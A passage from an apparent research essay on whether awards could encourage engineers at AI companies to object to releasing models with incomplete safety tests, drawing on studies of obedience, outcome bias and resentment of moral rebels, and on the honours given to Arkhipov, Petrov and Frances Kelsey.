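The evidence suggests that personality affects who refuses, but less than circumstances do, so an award may do more than honour people who would have refused anyway. In Palermo, students who scored higher on a scale of authoritarianism, which includes deference to established authority, were less likely to refuse. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo estimated that being much less authoritarian than average (by one standard deviation) would raise a student's chance of refusing from about 21% to 28%. Sitting with two students who refused raised it to 76%. Men and women were equally likely to refuse, and the Dutch experiment found no significant personality differences between those who obeyed, refused and reported.

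Baumert and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about everyday life. For seven days, they asked 1,108 people in Germany to report each time they saw someone break a moral norm. Lasting differences between people accounted for only about 30% of the variation in whether they did anything about it. People more confident in their abilities stepped in more often, and those who tended to make excuses for inaction did so less often.

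*Self-regulatory processes in the appraisal of moral courage situations* (2016) links personality to how people judge these situations. People who valued benevolence were more likely to see that someone had broken a norm, while people who tend to become inhibited under stress were more likely to think it risky to step in. A prize is unlikely to make an anxious engineer less anxious, but it has a better chance of changing how she sees her situation, for example how much support she expects if she objects.

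### Responsibility and the belief that objecting will work

In the German diaries, 678 people reported 1,965 incidents and acted on roughly a third of them, most often by speaking to the offender. An earlier diary study of German students, which Baumert and colleagues cite, found a rate of just under 15%. Many of the incidents involved strangers, and saying a few words to a stranger carries less risk than defying an employer.

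Baumert and colleagues asked how participants had felt each time. People were more likely to step in if they were angry, thought the offence serious, felt responsible for acting and believed they could act effectively. Fear, uncertainty and a sense of risk made it less likely. In an analysis that included all of these factors, only responsibility and the belief in being effective still predicted action. Each extra point for either one, on a scale from 0 to 5, roughly tripled the odds of stepping in, which would raise a one-in-three chance to about 60%.

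These figures compare each person's reactions on different occasions, so they cannot be explained by some people being naturally braver than others. But participants described their feelings after they had acted or walked away. Someone who did nothing might decide afterwards that it had been none of their business, in which case inaction would have reduced their sense of responsibility rather than resulted from a weak one.

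Experiments give some reason to think that responsibility causes people to intervene. In preliminary tests for Austin's *Sex Differences in Bystander Intervention in a Theft* (1979), bystanders stepped in to stop a theft only if they had made a verbal commitment beforehand. This fits Schmolke and Utikal's finding that a plain instruction made players more willing to report a cheat.

People who have acted bravely at work also report doing so when they felt responsible for dealing with a difficult situation, such as an error. Schilpzand, Hekman and Mitchell describe this in *An Inductively Generated Typology and Process Model of Workplace Courage*, which draws on 94 interviews with employees who had performed or seen a courageous act. SHRM's *Fostering Workplace Courage Can Benefit Organizations* recounts one of the interviews, with a woman who had made an error about a shuttle's weight. She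 asked a colleague for advice and, half an hour before the launch, told her boss. He was visibly upset, but the team redid the calculation and the launch went ahead.

Her case is much like the engineer's, but neither the interviews nor Beri and Baker's cases can show how many people felt just as responsible and said nothing.

A company can do much more than an award to make a particular engineer feel responsible for a particular test. It can name one person who must confirm that each test covers the final version, and ask her to agree in advance to stop the paperwork if it doesn't. An award might help a little by honouring people in ordinary testing jobs, so that others in those jobs see objecting as part of their work.

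Some experimental evidence also suggests that people are more likely to object when they believe it will work. In Fiorin's study, unpaid Afghan school staff reported more when the ministry might act. Research by Miceli, Near and colleagues, summarised in The Psychologist, also considers employees' belief in their own influence. If most award winners were people whose companies ignored and then dismissed them, other engineers could conclude that refusing is noble but useless. Honouring someone whose objection led the company to repeat a test would be more encouraging, provided the company allowed the jury to describe what happened.

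In the German diaries, people who thought a situation risky were less likely to confront the offender and more likely to act indirectly, for example by calling in an authority. Likewise, an engineer who fears her manager may be more willing to escalate than to refuse outright. An award open only to people who refused would exclude many who took the safer route, even though escalation may be just as likely to stop the release.

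### Uncertainty, anger and shared norms

Unlike the Palermo students, who knew that the researcher planned to deceive people, an engineer may be unsure whether an omission she has found is dangerous or harmless. Baumert (2020), in *Intervention against others' norm violations under ambiguity*, reports that such uncertainty strongly inhibits people from acting, but that some will bear a cost to find out more. An engineer might give up an evening to compare the dates in the logs, for example. A jury could encourage this by giving credit for careful checking, even when the check shows that nothing is wrong.

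Miceli and colleagues also recommend teaching employees what counts as sufficient evidence to speak out. An award could help with this even if nobody wanted to win it. If its independent jury published its reasons, staff at other companies could see how much an engineer needed to know for the jury to consider her objection reasonable.

When Baumert and colleagues considered only emotions, anger predicted fairly well whether people stepped in. An engineer who finds that a colleague has listed an old test as a pass may well be angry, but she is less likely to be angry about an honest disagreement over whether a test is hard enough, even though the danger could be greater. *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* reports that people feel emotions such as anger more strongly when they think others also condemn the act. An award could therefore strengthen an engineer's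 reaction by showing that respected people take missing tests seriously. However, the paper's studies relied on imagined scenarios and people's memories, and a stronger emotion does not always lead to action.

Employees may also misjudge what drives people to speak up. Chicago Booth Review describes research by Dungan, Young and Waytz in which concern for others and loyalty were the main factors connected with whistleblowing. The 150 people they surveyed, from many professions, expected organisational factors to matter much more than they appeared to. If AI staff make the same mistake, they may blame a colleague's silence on a poor reporting channel when he is worried about betraying his team. An award could address that worry by presenting refusal as loyalty to a model's users and to colleagues who would otherwise share the blame for an accident.

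### Allies and managers

Allies had by far the largest effect in Palermo. The two other students in the room were actors. One offered to give back her payment and called the plan unfair, and the other said she would rather leave than write a deceptive message. When they objected, the share of real participants who refused rose from 21% to 76%. Two participants said afterwards that they would have written the message if the others had not objected. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo suspect that other refusals, perhaps many, also came more from conformity than from conscience.

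Seeing others refuse or obey can lead people to do the same. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo describe two versions of Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, in which a scientist ordered participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. In one version, 90% of participants rebelled after watching several others rebel, and in the other, 92% went up to the maximum shock after watching someone else do so. An engineer who sees her colleagues sign off on incomplete tests is under similar pressure.

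An ally may help even without saying anything. For *The Positive Bystander Effect*, Fischer and Greitemeyer (2013) staged a bicycle theft. When stepping in looked dangerous, people were more likely to do it if another bystander was present, even though that bystander did nothing. Bystanders often make one another less likely to help, but here a second person may have made it feel safer to confront the thief.

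Most awards honour one person, which may be a mistake if people need an ally to refuse. A jury could also honour a colleague who supported the person who refused, for example by checking the logs with her or going with her to the meeting. Many more people can give this support than can lead a refusal, and engineers who expect support will have less to fear. However, colleagues are not always grateful to the person who objects.

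Managers seem to matter as well, though the evidence is weaker. *Generating the Moral Agency to Report Peers' Counterproductive Work Behavior* (Sumanth, Hannah and colleagues, 2024) reports three field studies of business professionals, staff at an academic institution and firefighters. Employees whose managers behaved ethically and talked about ethics felt more courage, confidence and responsibility, and were more willing to report colleagues' misconduct. In ordinary workplaces, the link was stronger where there was psychological safety, a shared belief that people can take risks with one another, such as admitting a mistake.

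Among firefighters, psychological safety had the opposite effect. Sumanth and colleagues suggest that crews who depend on one another in danger may be inclined to overlook small offences. An office-based AI team may become similarly forgiving in the last days before a launch. The studies also measured what employees said they would do about offences such as long lunch breaks and false expense claims, so they are a poor guide to whether someone would refuse a release. An outside award cannot change how a manager behaves from day to day, but one from the company's own chief executive might, if managers took it as a sign of how the company would judge them.

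Detert and Bruno identified 35 kinds of behaviour that employees often consider courageous, such as challenging a boss about strategy. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Courage to Be Candid* reports their finding that the more courageous people think a behaviour is, the less often it happens. People may avoid these acts because they are risky, or may call them courageous partly because they seldom see them. If risk is the main reason these acts are rare, a company would do better to make objecting less dangerous than to praise courage more.

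### Training, practice and role models

There is little good evidence that training makes people more likely to refuse. *Outcomes of Ethics Training Programs in the Workplace*, a review from May 2026, notes that earlier reviews focused on ethics teaching in universities. There seems to be no meta-analysis from 2025 or 2026 that pools trials of moral courage training and measures what people do afterwards. The Navy officers rated their own courage before and after an ethics training session, but Sekerka and colleagues analysed only the later ratings, so their study cannot show whether the session helped. Hekman has argued from the interviews on workplace courage that people can learn it, which may be true, but people's memories of brave acts cannot establish it.

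The Palermo experiment offers indirect evidence that practising refusal helps. In one version, a professor first asked each student to testify falsely that a colleague had defamed him. Only five students agreed, and Bocchiaro and Zimbardo excluded them. The professor then left, and the usual researcher came in and made his own request. Of the remaining students, 42% refused it, twice the normal rate. The five exclusions are far too few to explain the increase. Refusing once may have made it easier to refuse again, although meeting one dishonest academic may also have made the students suspicious of the next.

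An AI company could try something similar by having managers and testers rehearse, with the manager pressing for a signature and the tester refusing. The Palermo students faced the second request only minutes after the first, so it is unclear whether a rehearsal would help with a launch three months later.

The result most relevant to awards is that students who were told about a refusal they had not seen were not clearly more likely to refuse themselves. When the researcher mentioned that the previous student had refused, and a note on the screen repeated it, 26% of students refused, compared with 21% of those who were told nothing. With 100 students in each group, the true effect could plausibly lie between a fall of about 7 percentage points and a rise of about 17. This is discouraging for awards, because an engineer who reads about a prizewinner at another company is in much the same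 position as these students.

But the students learned nothing about who had refused or why, and nobody praised the decision. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo think the example may have been too abstract, and that it also lacked the pressure of sitting beside people who would disapprove. An award would supply a name, a story and the approval of people whom engineers respect. A prizewinner who visited other companies to talk to their testers could make the example more vivid, but the pressure would still have to come from colleagues who are there when the manager asks for a signature.

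## How people judge those who refuse and the harm they prevent

Colleagues and award juries who judge an engineer's refusal will have trouble seeing what she achieved, because if she was right, the harm she feared never happened. Psychologists have fairly solid evidence on how people judge a risky decision once they know its result. Their evidence on how people feel about someone who refuses to go along with a group is thinner and partly contradictory.

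### Good decisions with bad results

*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) provides the classic evidence for outcome bias in five experiments. In one case from the first experiment, chest pain had forced a 55-year-old man to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to go ahead. Twenty students rated the thinking behind this and other medical decisions on a scale from -3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). They gave the bypass decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and -0.05 when the man died. Across all matched cases, a good result added 0.7 points to the rating.

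The bias was absent in 46% of the pairs, where the students gave both versions the same rating, often because they remembered their earlier answer. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether results ought to count. Seven said no, but their ratings were still biased. In a later experiment, 29 people also predicted how competent each doctor would be in future. Even those who thought the result irrelevant tended to predict that the lucky doctors would be more competent.

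In the fifth experiment, only luck separated good results from bad ones. The 111 participants, all from a class on decision-making that Baron taught, imagined another student choosing decks of cards for both of them, with a red card winning each of them $20. Of the 56 who read that the student won twice, 18 became more willing to let that student choose again and 1 became less willing. Of the 55 who read that the student lost twice, 5 became more willing and 20 became less willing. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the first experiment with 692 people and again found that results affected the ratings.

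A jury that promised to ignore results would therefore probably still be influenced by them, and sometimes it would be wrong to try to ignore them. Baron and Hershey point out that a result is fair evidence when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew. A jury that cannot see a company's logs does not know what the engineer knew, so if the model later fails its test, the jury has some reason to think the engineer had seen warning signs. The less a company discloses, the more sensible it is for the jury to rely on the result, and the more the award will depend on luck.

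### How people judge the cautious choice

Refusing a release means turning down a gamble, and Baron and Hershey's third experiment tested how people judge such choices. Forty people rated someone who had to choose between a certain sum of money and a chance of a larger one. When the person turned down the gamble, the raters were also told what it would have paid. The table shows the average ratings, on a scale from -30 to 30.

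| Choice offered | Gambled and won | Gambled and lost | Played safe, gamble would have won | Played safe, gamble would have lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 for certain, or an 80% chance of $300 | 7.5 | -6.5 | 9.3 | 15.1 |
| $100 for certain, or a 50% chance of $200 | 3.0 | -8.9 | 12.4 | 18.1 |
| $20 for certain, or a 10% chance of $200 | 2.1 | -4.2 | 8.7 | 14.6 |

People who played safe were rated about six points lower when the gamble would have paid off. An engineer whose objection delays a model that then passes its test can expect a similar penalty. But the cautious choice still earned a better rating than a winning gamble in all three rows, though only slightly in the first, so false alarms may damage a refuser's reputation less than she fears.

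The comparison is too favourable to her, though, because the cautious person in the experiment took home a certain gain, while a postponed launch is a certain loss for the company. People may judge caution less favourably when they bear the loss themselves. If the company withdraws the model permanently, nobody will learn how the launch would have turned out.

People also seem to like tests, even useless ones. In the second experiment, a woman had a 5% chance of having a cancer, and she and her doctor had agreed to treat it at once only if the chance reached 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but also give a false alarm in 20% of healthy patients. A positive result would raise the chance of cancer only to about 17%, so under their agreement the X-ray could not change the decision. When the woman turned out to be healthy, the 41 participants nevertheless rated the doctor 16.8 for ordering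 the X-ray and -1.0 for not ordering it. When she had cancer, the ratings were 11.2 and -9.3.

This should help an engineer who asks the company to run a missing test, because most people already think such a request is prudent. It should help less if she refuses to approve a release and proposes no check that would satisfy her. A jury might also be too generous to someone who demanded a test that could not have changed the decision.

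### Lucky escapes that pass for successes

If nobody objects and the untested model happens to be harmless, the executives may conclude that they were right to release it. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) found that participants rated managers whose missions had escaped failure only by luck much like managers whose missions had succeeded. They argue that organisations fail to learn from near misses because they count them as successes and so feel safer, even if the statistical risk has not changed.

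Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin later found that the effect depends on how people interpret the event. According to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger next time and take more risks. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, written for workplace health specialists, states that most people find near misses reassuring and that safety professionals are almost alone in routinely treating them as warnings.

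A company can go a long time without an accident and wrongly conclude that its releases are safe. If each of ten releases had a 5% chance of causing serious harm, the company would still have a 60% chance of getting through all ten unharmed. An engineer who objected to the eleventh would have to persuade colleagues who had seen what looked like a perfect record. An award could help by publicising near misses, if the citation explained how close the harm had come. A citation saying only that a problem was "caught in time" might reassure people more than it warned them.

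### Why prevention earns so little credit

Voters make a similar mistake about disasters that governments could have prevented. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared American data on natural disasters, government spending and elections. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending after a disaster but not for spending on preparation. In data from 1988 to 2004, doubling relief payments before an election raised the incumbent's vote share by about half a percentage point. They also estimate that $1 spent on preparation prevents about $15 of future damage.

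How much an award can help depends on why voters react this way. They may know about the preparation and not value it, or they may never hear of it. A family that gets a relief cheque after a flood knows about the help, but a family whose house stayed dry may not know that a new flood wall protected it. An award can make an unknown act of prevention better known, but it would do much less to persuade people who already knew about the act and thought it a waste of money.

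Companies also neglect prevention, according to *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001), which takes its title from a remark by an engineer at a car company. Repenning and Sterman carried out more than a dozen case studies over a decade, in industries such as semiconductors, chemicals and oil. They describe how a team that skips maintenance gets more done at first, because machines take time to deteriorate. Managers see output rise and conclude that pressuring staff works. When the machines break down, the company rewards whoever gets production going again.

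Over time, these "war heroes" fill the senior posts and tend to favour people like themselves. One project leader told Repenning and Sterman that delivering projects under duress was how they had got ahead. Engineers at another company called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club", because everyone hid known faults, hoping someone else's would come to light first. AI company executives who rose by getting difficult launches out on time may struggle to see why anyone should be honoured for stopping one.

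Two of the companies escaped this pattern, partly by letting staff see the benefits of prevention. The chemicals company Du Pont built a game in which players ran a simulated plant and learned that extra maintenance raises costs before it lowers them. Plants that adopted the programme by the end of 1993 cut direct maintenance costs by an average of 20%, while costs rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that did not. Staff at a BP refinery in Lima, Ohio, later used the same game. Maintenance costs there rose by 30% in the first six months, but the managers had seen this happen in the game and persisted. Pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998.

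Neither case was a controlled trial, and the plants that adopted the programme may have had better managers to begin with. Still, the cases suggest that people get credit for prevention more easily when failures are common enough to count. A refinery with hundreds of pump failures a year can show that they have become rarer. An AI company can't show a fall in catastrophes it has never had, but it could count smaller failures that make a catastrophe more likely, such as releases whose safety tests covered only an earlier version of the model. If that number fell after an engineer objected, the company would have a measured improvement to recognise her for.

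### Resentment among those who went along

Even people who understand the danger may dislike the person who refused. Monin, Sawyer and Marquez (2008), in *The Rejection of Moral Rebels*, proposed that people resent a refuser whose example makes their own conduct look bad. In their first study, with 60 participants, people who had made a speech against their own beliefs preferred someone who had also complied to someone who had refused on principle. People who had not been asked to make a speech preferred the refuser.

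The next three studies used a detective game. Participants read about three burglary suspects, and the evidence pointed to the only black man among them. They then saw a form, supposedly from another participant, who had either accused the same man or refused to choose because the task was offensive. In the second study, with 49 people, those who had already accused the black suspect rated the refuser -0.67 on average and the obedient participant 0.50. Those who had only observed rated the refuser 0.98 and the obedient participant 0.12. The difference between the two groups' preferences was statistically significant, though neither preference was significant by itself. In the third study, with 117 men, those who had made the accusation again preferred the obedient participant, while observers had no clear preference.

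In the third study, participants expected the refuser to look down on them, and this expectation seemed to explain much of their dislike. In the fourth study, the dislike disappeared if participants had first spent eight minutes writing about a quality they were proud of, perhaps because they then felt less need to defend themselves. Follow-up experiments indicated that people react both to the refusal and to the moral stance behind it.

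This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is fragile. FORRT's *The rejection of moral rebels*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists two replications, from 2015 and 2023, and records both as failures. In the 2015 attempt, 75 people played the detective game online. Participants rated how much they would like to work with, befriend and respect the other person (Reinhart, 2017, *Resenting moral rebels*). The refuser scored lower than the obedient participant, as expected (0.27 against 0.98), but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

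Monin objected that the online version had replaced the eight-minute essay with a short question. Replication Index's *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 43)* argues that the original studies produced significant results suspiciously often and that the replication was too small to settle the matter. Everyone in the 2015 replication had taken part in the accusation, so it could not test the most useful claim for an award, that bystanders like refusers but participants do not.

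Research with other methods also suggests that objectors suffer socially. In three experiments, Wellman and colleagues found that people see moral objectors as less warm and punish them socially, though less so when the objector has formal power. Seniority may protect women less than men. In *Does Power Protect Female Moral Objectors?*, Kundro and Rothbard report that high-ranking women who object face more retaliation than men of similar rank. According to Wharton Executive Education, their remedy of presenting the objection as a concern for the organisation also helped people with little power. An engineer could, for example, tell her manager that the missing test exposes the company to a scandal, without calling the release immoral.

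Dhaliwal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Chronic monitoring for wrongdoing as a signal of immoral character*, found that people often think less of someone who punishes wrongdoing if that person constantly watches for it, and suspect them of wanting to bring others down. If this extends to people who raise objections, an engineer who happens to notice a missing test may get more sympathy than a colleague who checks everyone's logs each week, although the colleague probably prevents more harm. A prize jury that relied on popularity would then overlook the colleague.

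### Respect for confronting a superior

Other research is more encouraging. In London Business School's *Moral courage is a leadership competency*, Ena Inesi and Jaideep Rao describe five studies with more than 3,200 working adults. Participants gave higher status to employees who confronted a wrongdoer more powerful than themselves. They seem to have reasoned that confronting a boss is dangerous, so anyone who does it must care about others. In one experiment, participants gave up some of their own money to benefit these employees.

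These findings conflict less with the research on resentment than they seem to. Status is respect, and people can respect a colleague they find cold and would rather not work with. The observers also seem mostly to have been judging wrongdoing they had no part in, like the observers in Monin and colleagues' studies who preferred the refuser. Both sets of results could be right if taking part in the wrongdoing turns admiration for the refuser into resentment.

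Inesi and Rao go further and suggest that challenging authority may improve a person's career. They do not say in the article how large the gains in status were, and promotions are often decided by the superior whom the employee confronted and rarely by admiring strangers. About four in five of the whistleblowers in the lawsuits that Dey and colleagues studied faced retaliation. Inesi and Rao cite Susan Fowler, who became widely admired for exposing harassment at Uber in 2017. But harassment is plainly wrong, whereas an executive who thinks a safety test is adequate may be acting in good faith. Observers who see an honest disagreement have less reason to admire the engineer for confronting the executive.

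### What colleagues are likely to think of the engineer

On this evidence, the colleague who listed the old test as a pass is likely to resent the engineer most, followed by teammates who have already approved the release. Staff in other departments should be more willing to admire her because they had no part in the decision, although those who own stock may lose money if the launch slips. People outside the company who hear the story should view her most favourably, as long as they believe the danger was real.

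Timing could also matter. Participants in the detective game had already accused the suspect when they learned that someone else had refused. If the engineer objects before her teammates sign, they can still join her, and they have no decision of their own to defend. If she refuses on Sunday night, most of them will have already approved the release, and her refusal will look like a criticism of them. Nobody has tested this directly, but it is a reason for companies to ask for objections before signatures.

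An award would mostly increase approval among people who already approve of the refusal. Colleagues who went along with the release could resent the winner more, because the award publicly repeats the refusal's implied criticism of them. A winner who still works at the company may therefore need a different kind of citation from one who has left. Monin and colleagues' fourth study suggests that colleagues resent a refuser less when they feel secure about their own conduct, though the 2015 replication did not confirm this. A citation could help by crediting the people who ran the missing test after the winner objected, and by not naming anyone who had approved the release without it.

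### How a jury could judge without the result

The surest way for a jury to avoid outcome bias is to score each case before learning whether the model passed. Someone who does not vote could prepare a file that ends at the moment of the decision. When a decision has turned out badly, Baron and Hershey similarly recommend reviewing it from the decision-maker's point of view at the time.

This would work only for cases the jurors have not heard about, so it would be useless for a famous refusal or for an honour given decades later, when everyone knows the outcome. It would also require the company's records, so a company's own committee could do it more easily than an outside foundation.

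The jurors best qualified to assess a refusal on technical grounds are people who build and test similar models, but some of them will have approved releases with equally weak tests. If Monin and colleagues are right, those jurors may dislike a candidate whose refusal makes them feel criticised, and may believe they are marking her down for poor judgement. It would be safer to take evidence from these experts and from the engineer's colleagues, but leave the decision to people with no such releases to defend.

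## Honours for individuals who prevented disasters

The best-known honours for stopping or opposing something dangerous went to two Soviet officers, an American drug reviewer, a rocket engineer and three engineers on a Californian railway. In each case, the people who chose the winner already knew how events had turned out. Even so, historians disagree about what some of them achieved.

### Vasili Arkhipov and the nuclear torpedo

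On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American warships and aircraft surrounded a Soviet submarine, B-59, near Cuba. Its crew had been out of contact with Moscow for days and didn't know whether war had begun. The Americans dropped small explosive charges to signal it to surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Inside, the temperature was above 45°C, and men were fainting from the bad air.

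*55 Years After Preventing Nuclear Attack, Arkhipov Honored* (Davey, 2017) gives the popular version of what happened next. Captain Valentin Savitsky decided to fire the torpedo, which required the consent of three officers, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. If this version is right, Arkhipov was much like an engineer who withholds a signature required for a release.

The accounts of the officers who were there are less clear-cut. The famous story comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio intercept team, but his account in the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)* doesn't mention a veto. He says that Savitsky furiously ordered his men to ready the torpedo, then controlled his temper, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface.

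Other officers place the crisis later, after the submarine had surfaced to recharge its batteries. The National Security Archive (2022), a research group in Washington, recounts how an American plane flew low over the submarine, shining searchlights and firing its guns. Savitsky thought the war had started. He called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer was blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, so he called the captain back and calmed him down. The order never reached the torpedo officer. According to Peace News, which summarises research by the historian Serhii Plokhy, the Americans were signalling an apology for the plane's actions.

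In this second version, Arkhipov noticed a fact his captain had missed and passed it on in time, but he did not veto anything. This is closer to what an engineer does when she compares the dates in a test log and tells an executive what she found.

Arkhipov's only known public account does not settle what part he played. In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, a translation of a talk he gave in Moscow in 1997, he says that once the captain could see again, "it became clear" that the plane was firing past them, but he does not mention his own role. He also calls the 1995 newspaper article that first revealed the incident an attempt to defame Soviet military leaders.

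Historians disagree about how close the incident came to war. In Meduza's *Closer now than ever* (2024), Sergey Radchenko says that the evidence for Arkhipov's role is all oral history and not very convincing. Documents that Russia declassified in 2022 do not mention the incident, which proves nothing either way. In Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Radchenko agrees with another historian that the chance of Savitsky's actions leading to nuclear war was "exceedingly small". Voorhees (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at Sea*, compares nine published accounts, finds many contradictions, and concludes that nobody involved deserves the title "the man who saved the world". Voorhees also denies that good luck explains the peaceful ending, whereas Plokhy, in *A nuclear crisis is closer than you think*, credits "sheer luck" more than anything else. Savranskaya (2005),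 in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, draws on eyewitness interviews and takes the danger of war more seriously than Radchenko does.

Several officers agree that Savitsky gave the order to ready the torpedo, and Arkhipov probably helped change his mind. Nobody can know whether Savitsky would otherwise have fired it, or how the United States would have responded.

The incident does not seem to have harmed Arkhipov's career, since he retired as a vice admiral. He died in 1998. On the 55th anniversary of the incident, in 2017, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gave his family the first Future of Life Award and $50,000. The family was grateful, and his daughter said he had never considered his actions heroic. Nobody could ask Arkhipov whether he wanted the publicity, but his anger at the newspaper article suggests he might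 not have.

### Stanislav Petrov and the false alarm

In September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a command centre near Moscow that watched for American missile launches. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) describes how, shortly after midnight, the computer reported a launch with "high reliability", followed by several more. Petrov had been trained to expect hundreds of missiles in a real attack, but the system showed only five, and ground radar showed none. He told his commanders that it was a false alarm, although he could not be sure. Investigators later found that a satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missile launches.

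Although Petrov dismissed an alarm and an engineer who objects to a release raises one, both decline to vouch for a result they distrust, and both have to decide before they know all the facts. Russia Matters notes that Petrov described his decision as partly an educated guess. If the missiles had been real, the same sensible reasoning would have led him to make a terrible mistake.

Stanislav Petrov's superiors praised him at first, but their attitude changed after they examined the warning system and found many faults. He recalled in an article on Bright Star Sound that it became "uncomfortable for them to praise me". They also reprimanded him for failing to record all the details in his logbook, according to World BEYOND War's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77*. He left the military in 1984 and was at one point so poor that he grew potatoes to survive. An AI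 company could face a similar problem, because executives who publicly thank an engineer for finding a missing test also admit that their own process failed to catch the gap.

Tegmark (2018) reports in *$50,000 Award to Stanislav Petrov for helping avert WWIII* that Petrov's children did not learn what he had done until 1998, when a German journalist contacted the family. His wife had died the year before and may never have known. A retired Soviet commander's memoir made the story public around the same time.

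Honours followed slowly. In May 2004 the Association of World Citizens, a peace organisation based in San Francisco, gave Petrov its World Citizen Award in Moscow. CBS News reported that the association also launched a campaign to raise $1,000 for him because his pension was meagre. It honoured him again in 2006 at the United Nations in New York, and he received the Dresden Prize in 2013. The $50,000 Future of Life Award came in 2018, a year after his death and too late to relieve his poverty.

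Specialists doubt that Petrov prevented a nuclear war single-handedly. "Nobody would've pressed the button," Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, told Korducki. The computer sent alerts up the chain of command automatically, and Petrov could neither approve nor stop a strike. According to Podvig, Soviet leaders would have launched missiles only after direct evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. When Petrov received the Dresden Prize, Roggeveen, of the Lowy Institute in Australia, also pointed out that Soviet leaders would have made the decision on any counter-strike. Chatham House, a British research institute, takes a middle view. It describes Petrov as calming a situation that could have led to a preliminary command, which would have readied the system to transmit a launch order.

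Podvig nevertheless thinks Petrov showed "courage and guts" by contradicting a computer system the military was very proud of. Whether he saved the world depends on what Soviet generals would have done next, which nobody can check, but an honour for good judgement under pressure would be justified whichever specialist is right.

### The Future of Life Award

Arkhipov and Petrov were the first two winners of the best-known award for averting disasters. The Future of Life Institute says its *Future of Life Award* honours people who helped make today "dramatically better" without receiving much recognition at the time. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the institute, funds the $50,000 prize.

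Anyone can nominate as many candidates as they like for the Future of Life Institute's *Future Of Life Award*. The nomination form asks for up to 2,000 words on how the candidate helped to save thousands or millions of lives, or otherwise greatly improved the present, with evidence where possible. A successful nominator receives $3,000.

This finder's fee is a clever way to uncover acts that few people know about. But the criteria favour people whose achievements are enormous and leave evidence. If an engineer persuades her company to run a missing test and the model passes, her nominator can't say that she saved anyone.

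| Year | Winners | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Vasili Arkhipov | Helping to avert nuclear war in 1962 |
| 2018 | Stanislav Petrov | Helping to avert nuclear war in 1983 |
| 2019 | Matthew Meselson | Campaigning for the ban on biological weapons |
| 2020 | Viktor Zhdanov and William Foege | Helping to eradicate smallpox |
| 2021 | Joseph Farman, Susan Solomon and Stephen Andersen | Protecting the ozone layer |
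| 2022 | Eight people, including Carl Sagan and Paul Crutzen | Discovering and publicising nuclear winter |
| 2023 | Five people behind the films *The Day After* and *WarGames* | Reducing the risk of nuclear war through storytelling |
| 2024 | James Moor, Batya Friedman and Steve Omohundro | Founding work in computer ethics and AI safety |

The institute calls the award annual, but its list of winners ends in 2024. Only the first two of the 24 winners were honoured for a decision made on duty in an emergency. The rest mostly did research, campaigned, ran public health programmes or made films. Such work leaves publications, treaties and other records, which may be why it has come to dominate the list. The 2024 award, the only one about AI, went to scholars and not to anyone who had delayed a release.

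At the award's first ceremony, Tallinn said that this century's technologies could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, so "we will badly need more people like Arkhipov". Beatrice Fihn, whose campaign against nuclear weapons won that year's Nobel Peace Prize, hoped the award would encourage more people to stand up to the nuclear threat. At Petrov's ceremony a year later, she warned against relying on luck and heroes.

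### Frances Kelsey, whose job was to say no

Frances Kelsey had worked at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for only about a month when she received an application to sell thalidomide in September 1960. Doctors in Europe were already prescribing the drug widely as a sedative, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness. The law then allowed a company to start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey found the safety data inadequate and sent the application back. The company, Richardson-Merrell, resubmitted it several times and contacted her or her superiors about 50 times, but she kept asking for better evidence.

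In early 1961 Kelsey read a letter in a British medical journal that linked thalidomide to nerve damage. She asked the company about this, and later for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. That November, a German doctor linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. The company withdrew its application in March 1962.

Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but only about 17 known cases occurred in the United States. The company had given samples, supposedly for research, to more than 1,000 American doctors, and some of the mothers in those cases got the drug from them. Kelsey's refusal to approve the drug did not prevent all of the harm, but comparing the United States with Europe shows unusually clearly how much it did prevent. Such a comparison would seldom be possible for an AI model, because a rival company would have to release a very similar model without the safety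 test, and that model would have to harm people.

Kelsey first objected to thalidomide because the data were poor, not because she foresaw the birth defects, which were worse than anything the FDA had suspected. Her decision would have been just as reasonable if better data had shown the drug to be safe, but President Kennedy probably would not have given her a medal in that case. He presented it in August 1962, about three weeks after the *Washington Post* made her famous. The timing also suited supporters of a stricter drug law, which Congress passed that October. Kelsey insisted that her colleagues and the superiors who had backed her deserved credit too.

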